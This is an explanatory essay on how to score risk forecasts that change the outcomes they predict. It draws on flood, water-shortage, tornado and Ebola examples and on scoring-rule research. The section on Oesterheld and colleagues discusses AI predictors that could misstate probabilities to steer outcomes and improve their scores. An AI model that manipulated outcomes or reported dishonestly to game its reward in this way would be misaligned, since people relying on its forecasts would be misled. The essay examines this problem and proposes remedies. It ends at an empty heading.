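# How to score risk forecasts that prompt action against the harm they predict

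## Why a heeded warning can look like a false alarm

People who believe a risk forecast may act to prevent the harm it predicts. If they succeed, the harm does not occur and the forecast appears to have been wrong. A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes the predicted event less likely. Such forecasts occur in public health, engineering, climate policy and, more recently, predictions about artificial intelligence. They are hard to score because the usual methods compare the stated probability only with what happened, not with what would have happened without the warning.

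In the Book of Jonah, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, the people repent, and the city survives. Either the warning saved the city or it was never in danger. Readers know which is true because the narrator knows God's intentions, but nobody has such a narrator for a flood or an epidemic. When a grim projection persuades people to stay at home and cases stay low, some of them will ask why they bothered. This is called the preparedness paradox, in which successful preparation makes the danger look as if it had never been serious. People have had the same argument about the computer repairs made before the year 2000 and the phase-out of chemicals that thin the ozone layer.

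### From Venn to Merton

John Venn, in *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, a chapter of *The Logic of Chance*, used the example of Jonah to argue against John Stuart Mill. Mill hoped that a science of human nature might one day predict conduct as astronomy predicts the positions of the planets. Venn replied that publishing the Nautical Almanack, the yearly tables of those positions, has no effect on the planets, but publishing a prediction about people almost certainly changes what they do. He thought the problem arises when a prediction reaches the people it describes. An observer can know exactly what effect an announcement would have, and even tell a friend, without causing this problem.

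Jonah could not have avoided this problem by predicting the repentance and the reprieve instead. Venn pointed out that the repentance might then never have taken place. Jonah could, however, have said what would happen if the people repented and what would happen if they did not. Venn mentioned this only in passing, but most later attempts to make warnings scorable develop the same idea.

Elsewhere in the book, Venn called such predictions "suicidal" and gave a more ordinary example. In it, nine in ten English people who move to Madeira suffer from the move, while nine in ten consumptives benefit. An insurance office could cover English consumptives at either rate as long as its customers had not seen the tables. Once they saw them, every English consumptive would sign up as a consumptive. That would change the mix of customers behind both sets of figures, even though the tables were correct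 when the office compiled them.

The American sociologist Robert Merton took up the idea in a 1936 paper on the unanticipated consequences of social action. His better-known essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), deals with the reverse case. In it, Merton imagined a sound bank in 1932 that fails because depositors hear a rumour of insolvency and rush to withdraw their money. In a footnote, he defined the suicidal prophecy as one that alters behaviour so much that it "fails to be borne out", and called it important but did not pursue it. Of the bank, he wrote that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along. The collapse seems to confirm a rumour that was false when it began and, in the same way, a quiet outcome can just as easily seem to refute a warning that was true when given.

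### Two probabilities for one danger

Jonah's forecast was all or nothing, but modern forecasters usually state probabilities, and judges check these in two main ways. The first is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, rain falls on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, but judges can grade a single forecast with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if the event does not happen, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%.

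Now take an invented case. A hydrologist thinks a riverside town has a 60% chance of a spring flood if the council leaves the levee alone, and a 4% chance if the council raises it. She also thinks the council is 90% likely to raise it. Her overall probability of a flood is

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 60% = 9.6%, or about 10%.

The 60% is the no-action risk, the probability of the harm if people do not take a stated set of protective actions. The 10% is an all-things-considered forecast, which accounts for the response she expects. Both can be correct for the same river in the same spring because only the first assumes that people don't take those actions. A council deciding whether to pay for the levee needs the 60% and the 4%. An insurer pricing this season's policies needs the 10% because it has no say over the levee.

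Suppose the council raises the levee and the spring stays dry. The 10% forecast then scores 0.01 and the 60% forecast scores 0.36. The hydrologist's beliefs are the same in either case, but her score is excellent or poor depending on which number the local newspaper printed. The 60% should not be scored against this outcome, because it was a forecast for a spring in which the council did nothing. Publishing only the 10% is also risky, which is Venn's point about the reprieve. A council that mistakes 10% for the size of the danger may leave the levee as it is, and the chance of a flood is then 60%.

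Raising the levee protected the town, so the dry spring is weak evidence about whether the levee needed raising and should hardly change anyone's mind about the 60% forecast. Take a resident who gives even odds to the hydrologist's view and to a rival view on which the river was never going to flood. With the levee raised, a dry spring had a 96% chance on the hydrologist's view and a 100% chance on the rival one, so the resident's confidence in the hydrologist should fall only from 50% to 49%. If the council had done nothing, a dry spring would have had only a 40% chance on the hydrologist's view, and the resident's confidence in her should have fallen to 29%.

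Harm can also fail to occur by luck, a possibility that the story of Jonah leaves out. Even if the 60% forecast was exactly right, the river had a 40% chance of staying within its banks with no help from anyone, so the quiet spring could have been luck even if the warning was sound and the response sensible. Luck often matters in real hazards too. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes an episode of extreme waves in which one buoy recorded a maximum of around 10 metres. Flooding and damage on shore depend on the tide, the shape of the coast and the seabed, and small differences in how the storm develops, so one bay can be badly damaged while the next has little damage, even though the danger was real and no precaution spared the second bay.

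### Marking down good warnings and excusing bad ones

A judge who knows only that a warning was given and that the harm did not occur can mark down a forecaster whose warning worked, or accept a claim of prevention (the claim that a predicted harm did not occur because people acted on the warning) from a forecaster who was mistaken. Forecasters can make that claim about almost any predicted harm that did not occur, since somebody nearly always did something between the warning and the deadline.

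Forecasters who are marked down for successful warnings learn to say less, or to wait until the danger is so close that it is obvious. Marking down these warnings may also deny credit to the people who act on them, as some evidence from elections suggests. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared presidential results in American counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each vote. Relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in a county. Using national totals, Healy and Malhotra separately estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, won no detectable votes. Yet they estimated that each dollar of it prevented more than $7 of damage within one election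 cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages over the projects the government chose to fund, so additional projects might return less. Each year from 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of about $3 billion on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

The preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention hides the harm it averted, cannot fully explain why voters fail to reward spending on disaster preparedness. Healy and Malhotra list voters' inability to see prevented floods as one possible reason among several, but their own tests suggest that voters reward direct payments to individuals. When they separated these payments from collective relief such as debris removal, only the direct payments won votes, even though voters can see a cleared street.

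In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the idea that voters are indifferent to prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, and 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, against 20% who wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election. Extra spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief, even though the question mentioned the higher taxes and cuts to other programmes that paid for it. Referendum results weakly support this finding. Of 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures put to voters between 1990 and 2022, 82% passed, compared with 75% of legislative referendums in general over a similar period. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters would reward prevention if they heard about it, but that relief gets the publicity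 because it follows a newsworthy disaster.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, since one measured what voters did with the information they already had, while voters in the other were told what the governor had spent. Neither fully tests the preparedness paradox. The survey varied the governor's spending but not what happened afterwards, so it doesn't show how voters would treat a governor who raised taxes to prepare for a flood that never came. Both studies also concern politicians. A forecaster probably has a harder time getting credit, since a mayor can at least point to the levee.

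Accepting every claim of prevention also does damage, because no forecast of harm could then count as wrong and exaggerating would not hurt a forecaster's reputation. The public would keep paying for unnecessary precautions and might stop listening to warnings, as the villagers do in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. In Carnation, a town in Washington State where a warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to see whether an alarm was real, though she knew this was probably the wrong decision.

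Tornado warnings allow a cleaner test of that worry than warnings of most other hazards do. Sheltering can save a life but has no effect on the tornado, so heeding a warning cannot turn it into a false alarm. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, including those where a tornado struck at a different place or time from the one in the warning. Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 residents of the southeastern states in 2016 and matched their answers to five years of local records. A county's false-alarm ratio, the share of its tornado warnings that no tornado followed, did not predict whether people took protective action. Respondents seem not to have known the ratio, since their estimates were unrelated to the record and they thought the warnings more accurate than they were. Surprisingly, those who believed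 false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. But the average ratio in the respondents' counties was about 87%, and roughly three in ten respondents lived where every recent warning had been false. With so few counties with reliable warnings for comparison, an effect would have been hard to find.

Casualty records suggest that false alarms do make people less responsive to warnings. A 2009 study by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios, after allowing for factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of the warning. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. A survey of 804 people by Trainor and colleagues found that the actual ratio predicted protective behaviour but not what people believed the ratio to be.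 Sources disagree about how to interpret a University of Washington experiment. PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, presented it as the first evidence that false alarms make people ignore weather warnings, while Lim and colleagues list the same research among findings of no effect, because lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly change compliance.

Deaths and injuries deserve more weight here than questionnaire answers because they reflect what people did, not what they remember or intend. On that basis, false alarms probably do lead to more deaths. However, areas with poor warning records may differ in ways that the statistics miss, and the size of the effect is unsettled. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reaches the same conclusion and recommends that agencies be open with the public to limit the loss of trust.

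Reducing false alarms has drawbacks too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that American forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning. They issued fewer false alarms as a result, but also missed more tornadoes and gave residents less time to take cover. Simmons thought the change had merit, given what he and Sutter had found about deaths. Tornado forecasters can at least debate this tradeoff with figures for both false alarms and missed tornadoes, because they can check afterwards whether a tornado occurred, whereas the hydrologist whose council raised the levee has no comparable way to check the forecast.

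## What ordinary scoring rewards when the forecast changes the outcome

A forecaster who knows how judges will score her may let the score influence what she publishes. A proper scoring rule is meant to make honesty her best policy: she gets the best expected score by stating her true probability, provided that the forecast does not affect the outcome. The Brier score is such a rule. If the true probability of a flood is p and she publishes q, her expected Brier score is

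(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Here (q − p)² is her error, and p(1 − p) measures the flood's unpredictability, which is greatest when p is 50%. She can change only her error, so she scores best by publishing p.

Once people react to the forecast, p depends on q. The forecaster can then improve her score both by reducing her error and by making the flood easier to predict. Most researchers who study scoring rules assume that the forecast cannot affect the outcome. According to Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, McCarthy stated this assumption openly in a 1956 paper.

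### A town that reacts to the number

Take another invented riverside town, with a 60% chance of a flood if nobody acts. Action is 90% effective, so it cuts the chance to 6%. Suppose also that the probability of action equals the published forecast, so that a forecast of 30% gives a 30% chance that the town acts. If the hydrologist publishes q, the probability of a flood is

0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.06 × q = 0.6 − 0.54q.

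The table compares three forecasts she might publish.

| Published forecast | Chance of a flood afterwards | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.0% (no-action risk) | 27.6% | 0.105 | 0.200 | 0.305 |
| 41.8% (best expected score) | 37.4% | 0.002 | 0.234 | 0.236 |
| 39.0% (self-consistent) | 39.0% | 0 | 0.238 | 0.238 |

A self-consistent forecast is a published probability that is still correct after people react to it. Here that probability, q, solves q = 0.6 − 0.54q, so q is 0.6 ÷ 1.54, or about 39%.

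A hydrologist who cares only about her Brier score will publish 41.8%. Across a thousand such towns, that forecast would lead to about 374 floods, compared with 276 if she had published the no-action risk of 60%. The Brier score therefore rewards a forecast that leads to 98 more floods. The self-consistent forecast would lead to slightly more floods than the 41.8% forecast, at 390.

The best-scoring forecast is slightly above 39% because the extra alarm prompts extra action. That moves the chance of a flood further below 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict and improves her score by more than the small error lowers it. The adjustment prevents floods only by luck, because the score rewards predictability whether that means more floods or fewer. If the no-action risk were 90% and action only halved it, the self-consistent forecast would be 62.1%, but the best-scoring one would be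 59.2%. By understating the danger, she would discourage action and push the chance of a flood up to 63.4%, again further from 50%.

### When a self-consistent forecast exists

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting is generally impossible because public predictions can defeat themselves. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) answered him in *The Predictability of Social Events*, concluding that a correct public prediction can exist even if economic decision-makers believe it. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year about election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or towards the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect).

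The flood example shows how the proof works. If the hydrologist publishes 0%, the chance of a flood is 60%, which is above her forecast. If she publishes 100%, the chance is 6%, which is below it. If the town's reaction has no sudden jumps, the chance must equal the forecast somewhere in between, and that forecast is self-consistent. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

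The proof requires that the reaction be continuous and that the forecast and the outcome lie within the same fixed range, as probabilities do. It shows that a self-consistent forecast exists but gives no method of finding it, and a forecaster who wants to calculate it must know how people will react. Such a forecast exists in the flood example, but Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

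The continuity assumption fails when people act only above a threshold. Suppose the town acts only if the published forecast is at least 50%, and that action again cuts the risk from 60% to 6%. Then no forecast the hydrologist publishes can be correct, because any forecast below 50% leaves the risk at 60%, and any forecast of 50% or more cuts it to 6%. Boeken and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a Covid forecast above 50% always triggers social distancing that prevents the wave, and any lower forecast guarantees the wave.

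In the threshold case, the Brier score offers almost no guidance on which forecast to publish. Publishing 50% gives an expected score of 0.25 and a 6% chance of a flood, while publishing 49% gives an expected score of 0.252 and a 60% chance.

However, this problem depends on the hydrologist knowing exactly where the threshold is. If she thinks it could be anywhere between 40% and 60%, her estimate of the probability of action rises gradually over that range, and a self-consistent forecast exists again, at about 45%. The problem is therefore likely to be worst where an official trigger level is public.

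### Stable forecasts and best-scoring ones

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), the computer scientists Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues set out a general framework for predictions that alter what they predict. A prediction is performatively stable if no other prediction would have fitted the resulting outcomes better, and performatively optimal if it has the best expected score when each prediction is scored on the outcomes it would produce. In the first flood example, 39% is stable and 41.8% is optimal.

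A forecaster can find the stable forecast by trial and error, even if she doesn't know how people react. Suppose the hydrologist advises a large number of identical towns. She publishes 60%, and 27.6% of them flood. The next year she publishes 27.6%, fewer towns act, and 45.1% flood. If she keeps publishing the previous year's frequency, the flood frequency goes to 35.6%, then 40.7%, and settles at 39%, because each swing is 54% as large as the one before. The method requires many similar cases and a reaction that is fairly smooth and stays the same from year to year. In the threshold case, where the reaction is abrupt, the forecasts would alternate between 60% and 6% forever.

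Perdomo (2025) later dropped the smoothness requirement in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, pointing out that thresholds are common in practice. School counsellors, for example, often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed level. His solution is to let the forecaster choose at random between nearby forecasts. The hydrologist in the threshold example could publish 50% in about 19% of springs and 49.9% in the rest. Floods would then occur in about half of all springs, so she would be well calibrated to anyone who treats 49.9% and 50% as the same forecast.

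This is a poor result for the town, which could have had floods in only 6% of springs if she had published 50% every time. Perdomo draws a similar conclusion from his own example, in which the event is always one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster who mixes forecasts at and just above 50% is almost perfectly calibrated but gets an expected Brier score of about 0.25, practically the worst available. Publishing 0% or 100% would score 0.01. Perdomo's method also needs repeated cases to learn from, so it can't help with a one-off event.

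### How far a score can pull a forecaster

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) investigated how far the best-scoring forecast can be from a self-consistent one. They were interested in AI systems that only make predictions, but their mathematics applies equally to human experts. They assume that the forecaster knows how people will react, that the judge does not, and that the forecaster cares only about her expected score. Chan (2022) had already shown in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and had proposed a simple class of rules to prevent it in a model that includes audits.

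A scoring rule is strictly proper if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues found that for every such rule, there are reactions to forecasts under which the best-scoring forecast is not self-consistent, even though a self-consistent one exists. If the reaction is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth ones, the best-scoring forecast is almost certain not to be self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0% or 100%.

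For the Brier score, they showed that the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probability is at most the strength of the reaction multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. In the flood example, each extra percentage point in the forecast lowers the risk by 0.54 points, and the best-scoring forecast is 8.2 points from 50%. Multiplying these gives 4.4 points, which is the gap between the 41.8% forecast and the resulting 37.4% risk. The incentive to forecast dishonestly is therefore weak if people barely react or if the forecast is close to 50%.

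The gap can be larger when there are more outcomes. In 948 simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated reactions, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast probabilities and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. The simulations with two outcomes covered only reactions in which a higher forecast makes the event more likely or has no effect, so they don't measure the errors for warnings that make the harm less likely.

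If there are only two outcomes and the judge knows a limit on how strongly people react, she can design a scoring rule that makes the gap as small as she likes, but the penalties become very uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a rule that might pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. With three or more outcomes, such as no flood, a minor flood and a severe one, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for all reactions of a given strength.

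When forecasts are self-fulfilling, more than one may be self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example much like Merton's bank, in which forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would each turn out to be correct. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so a forecaster who cares only about her score has no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably save the bank. Warnings don't have this problem if a higher forecast always makes the harm less likely, since at most one forecast can then be self-consistent.

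The incentive to steer outcomes also weakens when no single forecaster has much influence. In a prediction market, people bet on an event and the price serves as a forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has little weight in the market, the equilibrium price is close to a self-consistent forecast.

### Removing the reward for predictability

One remedy is to make forecasters compete. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, considers a decision-maker who asks for a separate forecast for each possible action. Each forecast takes the action as given, so it doesn't have to account for the decision-maker's reaction, but the forecaster can still influence which action is chosen. In Hudson's example, taken from Othman and Sandholm (2010), one plan has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker chooses the better plan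 and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If she falsely reports 20% for the better plan, the decision-maker chooses the worse one, and the false forecast is never tested. The worse plan's outcome is easier to predict, so the forecaster's expected score improves to 0.19.

Hudson's joint scoring rule gives each forecaster her own score minus the average score of her rivals. A more predictable outcome improves everyone's score, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision and can do better only by being more accurate than the others. The decision-maker compares the most favourable forecast for each plan and picks the best. If one forecaster understates the prospects of the best plan, a rival can report it honestly, get it chosen and outscore her. If one exaggerates the prospects of a bad plan and the decision-maker chooses it, a rival can outscore her by giving its true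 probability. Hudson proves that at equilibrium the decision-maker takes her preferred action and every forecaster is honest about it. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can achieve this.

Subtracting a rival's score also works in the flood example. Suppose the town reacts to the average of two hydrologists' forecasts, and a judge gives each her own Brier score minus the other's. The flood's unpredictability affects both scores equally, so it cancels out. Each hydrologist then does best by publishing 39%, whatever the other publishes.

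Hudson's theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real experts do not. They also describe only equilibrium behaviour, and the basic version gives only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes. Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained to compete kept improving in accuracy, and the simulated decision-maker kept getting better results. Networks trained without competition became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results levelled off earlier. These results are encouraging, but the competing forecasts came from copies of the same network, so rival experts with different information could behave differently.

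Boeken and colleagues prove that some such change is necessary. If forecasts can influence actions in any way at all, no ordinary scoring rule reliably rewards correct forecasts, even when the forecaster gives a separate probability for each action. For this general case, they propose removing unpredictability from the score and judging only the error, which requires estimating the true probability from repeated outcomes. Suppose ten similar towns all receive a forecast of 60% and three of them flood. The squared gap between 30% and 60% is 0.09, and a correction for chance in a small sample reduces the estimated error to 0.067. With enough such cases, forecasters would have every reason to publish 39%. However, the method needs at least two outcomes for each action that people take.

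In the flood example, Hudson's competition and Boeken and colleagues' error-only score restore the incentive to forecast honestly. But of the three forecasts in the table, both encourage the one that leads to the most floods.

### Honesty, accuracy and value

Whether that is a fault depends on what the score is for. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, named three ways a weather forecast can be good. Consistency, which amounts to honesty, means that the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement. Quality, or accuracy, means that it matches what happens. Value means that it benefits the people who use it to make decisions.

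Accuracy and value can diverge even when forecasts have no effect on the weather. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but of little use. A computer model that predicts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly but may help a forecaster write a good public forecast. Murphy also noted that if people measure quality too simply, a more accurate forecast may be less valuable. In the flood example, lowering the forecast from 60% to 41.8% improves the expected Brier score, but more towns flood.

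Honesty is harder to judge, because it depends on what the hydrologist says the published number means. If she labels 60% as the chance of a flood should the town do nothing, she is reporting exactly what she believes. If she calls it simply the chance of a flood, it is misleading, since she expects the chance to fall to 27.6% once the forecast is out. A judge usually can't see what she believes. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, checked 590 days of temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City but could not assess consistency, because they had no access to the forecasters' judgements. They observed that consistency is the only one of Murphy's three qualities that a forecaster fully controls.

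There is a serious argument for rewarding forecasts for their value. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it by influencing decisions. It seems perverse to mark down a warning that prevents a flood. *Forecast verification* goes further and accepts that deliberately forecasting a rare event too often may be justified when missing it would have serious consequences, as with fog at airports.

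But a score that rewarded value alone would encourage the hydrologist to choose forecasts for their effect on the town. In the flood example, the most valuable forecast is 100% if raising the levee costs less than 54% of the damage a flood would do, and 0% if it costs more, so she would never have a reason to publish what she believes. The forecast of 100% would also work only while the town trusted her. A flood would follow just 6% of those forecasts, and the tornado records suggest that people take warnings less seriously after many false alarms. The airport doesn't need an exaggerated forecast, since it can act whenever the honest probability of fog reaches 10%.

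Value also depends on things the forecaster does not control, so a hydrologist would earn nothing for an accurate warning that the council ignored. The judge would have to put a figure on everything the council cares about. Hudson considers this difficult in general, and he adds that the outcome itself may change what the decision-maker wants or her ability to report it honestly. If the forecaster chooses a number to frighten the council, an insurer can't use it to price a policy.

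Boeken and colleagues propose a compromise for decision-makers who always take the action that looks best given the forecasts. Paying the forecaster according to the decision-maker's results gives her a reason to lead them to the right action, but she loses nothing by reporting false probabilities that lead to the same choice. Adding a small bonus for accuracy gives her a reason to report the true probability for the action they take, provided that the bonus is too small to make steering the decision worthwhile. To set the bonus, the judge must know the smallest difference in expected benefit between any two actions. A company choosing between two marketing campaigns may be able to estimate that difference, but a town that has never seen its levee tested probably can't.

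## Writing a forecast that can be scored after people act

A judge can use these scoring methods only if she knows what a forecast assumes about people's actions. Hudson's competition, for example, needs a separate probability for each plan, and few public warnings give these. A forecaster who wants to provide them names the harm and a date, lists the protective actions that count, and chooses a baseline. She then states how likely people are to take each course of action, how likely the harm is if they do, and what evidence would count against the forecast, all before the outcome is known.

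### Rewriting a vague warning

In an invented example, an engineer at a city's water company warns the council in January that "without urgent action, the city could face a catastrophic water shortage". Nobody could score this warning, because "could" fits any probability above zero, "urgent action" might mean handing out leaflets or rationing water, and there is no deadline.

The engineer starts with the harm and the date. Her revised warning is that the company will cut off at least 50,000 households for a full day or longer before 31 October. The company publishes its cut-offs, so a judge can settle the question without asking her what she meant.

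Next the engineer lists the actions. The city already bans garden watering, and on 1 February the council will vote on a cap of 100 litres a day for each resident, to run from March to October. She names the cap as the protective action and specifies its size and dates, so that she can't later credit a minor measure, such as posters about shorter showers, with saving the city. She and the judge agree not to score her probabilities for either outcome of the vote if the council chooses a looser cap or waits until August to impose one. She thinks this unlikely enough to leave out of her arithmetic.

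She then needs to specify a baseline, because "if nobody acts" can mean at least three things. The table shows her probability under each meaning, followed by her all-things-considered forecast.

| Assumption | Chance of cut-offs | Can a judge test it? |
|---|---|---|
| No protective action at all: the council lifts the watering ban and imposes no cap | 70% | Almost certainly not, as the council won't lift the ban in a drought |
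| Current policy continued: the ban stays and there is no cap | 50% | Only if the council rejects the cap |
| No action caused by this forecast: the council decides as if the engineer had said nothing | 32% | Not directly, once she has published |
| The expected response to the forecast | 18.5% | Yes |

The 70% measures the full size of the hazard, but the council needs the 50% because it is deciding whether to do more than it already does. "Current policy" also needs a date. Without one, people could later dispute whether it included a measure the council had announced but not yet started.

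The 32% comes from the engineer's guess about what the council would do without her warning. Councillors can see the reservoir falling, so she gives them a 40% chance of imposing the cap anyway. The risk of cut-offs is 5% with the cap and 50% without it, so the overall risk is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 50% = 32%. She thinks her warning will raise the chance of a cap to 70%, which lowers the risk to 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 18.5%. If she later wants credit for her warning, she can claim the drop from 32% to 18.5%, but not the much larger drop from 50% to 18.5%.

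The finished forecast might read: "If the watering ban continues without a cap, there is a 50% chance that we will cut off at least 50,000 households for a day or longer before 31 October. With the cap, the chance is 5%. We think the council is 70% likely to vote for the cap, so our overall forecast is 18.5%."

Suppose the council imposes the cap and there are no cut-offs. The judge gives the 5% forecast of cut-offs with a cap a Brier score of 0.0025, the 70% forecast that the cap would pass 0.09, and the overall forecast of cut-offs 0.034. She leaves the 50% forecast unscored because it applied only if the council rejected the cap. If the council rejects the cap and the cut-offs happen, the overall forecast scores a much worse 0.66. The engineer's separate scores are 0.25 for the cut-offs and 0.49 for the vote, so the larger error was in predicting the vote.

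The date of the vote affects whether the forecast can be scored fairly. On 1 February nobody knows whether the spring will be wet, but a council that waited until May would know. The chance of cut-offs without a cap might be 80% after a dry spring and 20% after a wet one, which still averages 50% if each kind of spring is equally likely. But if the council imposed the cap after 90% of dry springs and 50% of wet ones, most years without a cap would have wet springs, and cut-offs would occur in only 30% of the years without a cap. A judge who compared the 50% forecast with those years would mark the engineer down for a correct answer to the council's question. To avoid this, the engineer can tie her forecast to a decision made before the rain, or give separate probabilities for dry and wet springs.

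Finally, she says what would count against her forecast. As with the raised levee, a summer without cut-offs under the cap would hardly test the 50%. She could add that if less than half the usual rain falls by June, the reservoir will be under 40% full even with the cap. A much fuller reservoir after so little rain would suggest she had exaggerated the danger, whatever the council did. She could also agree not to credit the cap with preventing anything if metered water use falls by less than 10%.

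### The 2014 Ebola estimate

Readers can miss a condition even when the forecaster states it. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated how far Ebola might spread in Liberia and Sierra Leone. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, used a spreadsheet model that tracked patients day by day through incubation and illness. Patients' chances of infecting others depended on whether they were in hospital, in a community setting with safer care and burial, or at home without isolation. The CDC estimated that if trends continued without additional interventions or changes in community behaviour, the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases.

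Much of this estimate was well written, because it had a place, a date and a stated condition. Meltzer and colleagues also estimated that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or safer community settings by late December. If a rapid expansion of treatment units began on 23 September, they estimated, new cases would peak at 1,335 a day. A month's delay would raise the peak to 4,178, and after two months' delay there would be 10,184 new cases a day by 20 January.

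They gave no probability for any of these courses of action, although they wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as countries carried out their promised measures. The condition was already false by the day of release. Infection Control Today's *CDC develops new modeling tool* carried a notice that the figures used August data, left out the American relief effort then under way and did "not reflect current conditions".

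Some headlines left out the forecast's condition, though some news reports included it. Sheridan's (2014) headline, *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015*, had no condition. Live Science's *Ebola Epidemic* explained that the 1.4 million figure applied only if efforts did not increase, and quoted the CDC's director, Tom Frieden, as saying that a surge in effort could "break the back of the epidemic".

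The epidemic ended in 2016 with fewer than 29,000 reported cases. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (Washington and Meltzer, 2015) compared the model with events in Liberia alone. The model projected about 23,000 reported cases there by 31 October 2014 without further interventions or changes in behaviour, and the actual number was 6,525. CDC replied in its *Questions and Answers* (2015) that its earlier estimates had looked at what could happen if nobody acted to slow the disease. Since then, it said, health workers had built treatment units, handed out home care kits and taught communities about the disease, and people had changed their behaviour.

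Critics of such estimates object that people whose neighbours are dying avoid the sick and change how they bury the dead, even if no government or aid agency tells them to. Meltzer and colleagues had already listed such spontaneous changes among the limitations of their method, and suggested that it might be more appropriate to project no more than about three months ahead. The January estimate was for a date almost five months after their last data.

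Their condition excluded these changes, so the estimate can't simply be called wrong. But the condition also makes the estimate less useful to anyone deciding how many treatment units to build, because they need to know what would happen if frightened people took precautions but no new units opened. Washington and Meltzer estimated that treatment units alone prevented 2,244 Liberian cases between 23 September and 31 October. That is about 14% of the gap between the model's 23,000 cases and the 6,525 that Liberia reported. Safer care and burial in the community, precautions people took unprompted, and errors in the model could all have contributed to the rest.

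Other researchers disagreed about the course of the epidemic as it happened. Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014), in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, reported that different models produced different results for Liberia. Drake, Kaul and colleagues (2015), in *Ebola Cases and Health System Demand in Liberia*, included changes in behaviour in their model. According to *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic*, each case in Liberia led to well under one new case on average from mid-October to 21 December, while each case in Sierra Leone led to about 1.9. A separate forecast for each country would therefore have been easier to judge.

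A forecast that is conditional on what people do should still be judged on how well it extrapolates. When Meltzer and colleagues checked their model about two weeks beyond its data, it was within 9% of the reported cases in both countries. Forecasting five months ahead is much harder because small errors in the growth rate compound. Their model gave about 8,000 reported cases in the two countries by 30 September. If cases then doubled every 20 days, there would be about 390,000 by 20 January. Doubling every 15 days would give 1.4 million, and doubling every 30 days would give 106,000. The published range did not reflect this uncertainty, because its two ends differed only in the correction for unreported cases.

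It is therefore unfair to call the 1.4 million figure a failed prediction, but the CDC's reply does not show that the figure was accurate. Nobody tested it on the date and under the condition that Meltzer and colleagues stated.

### Report 9

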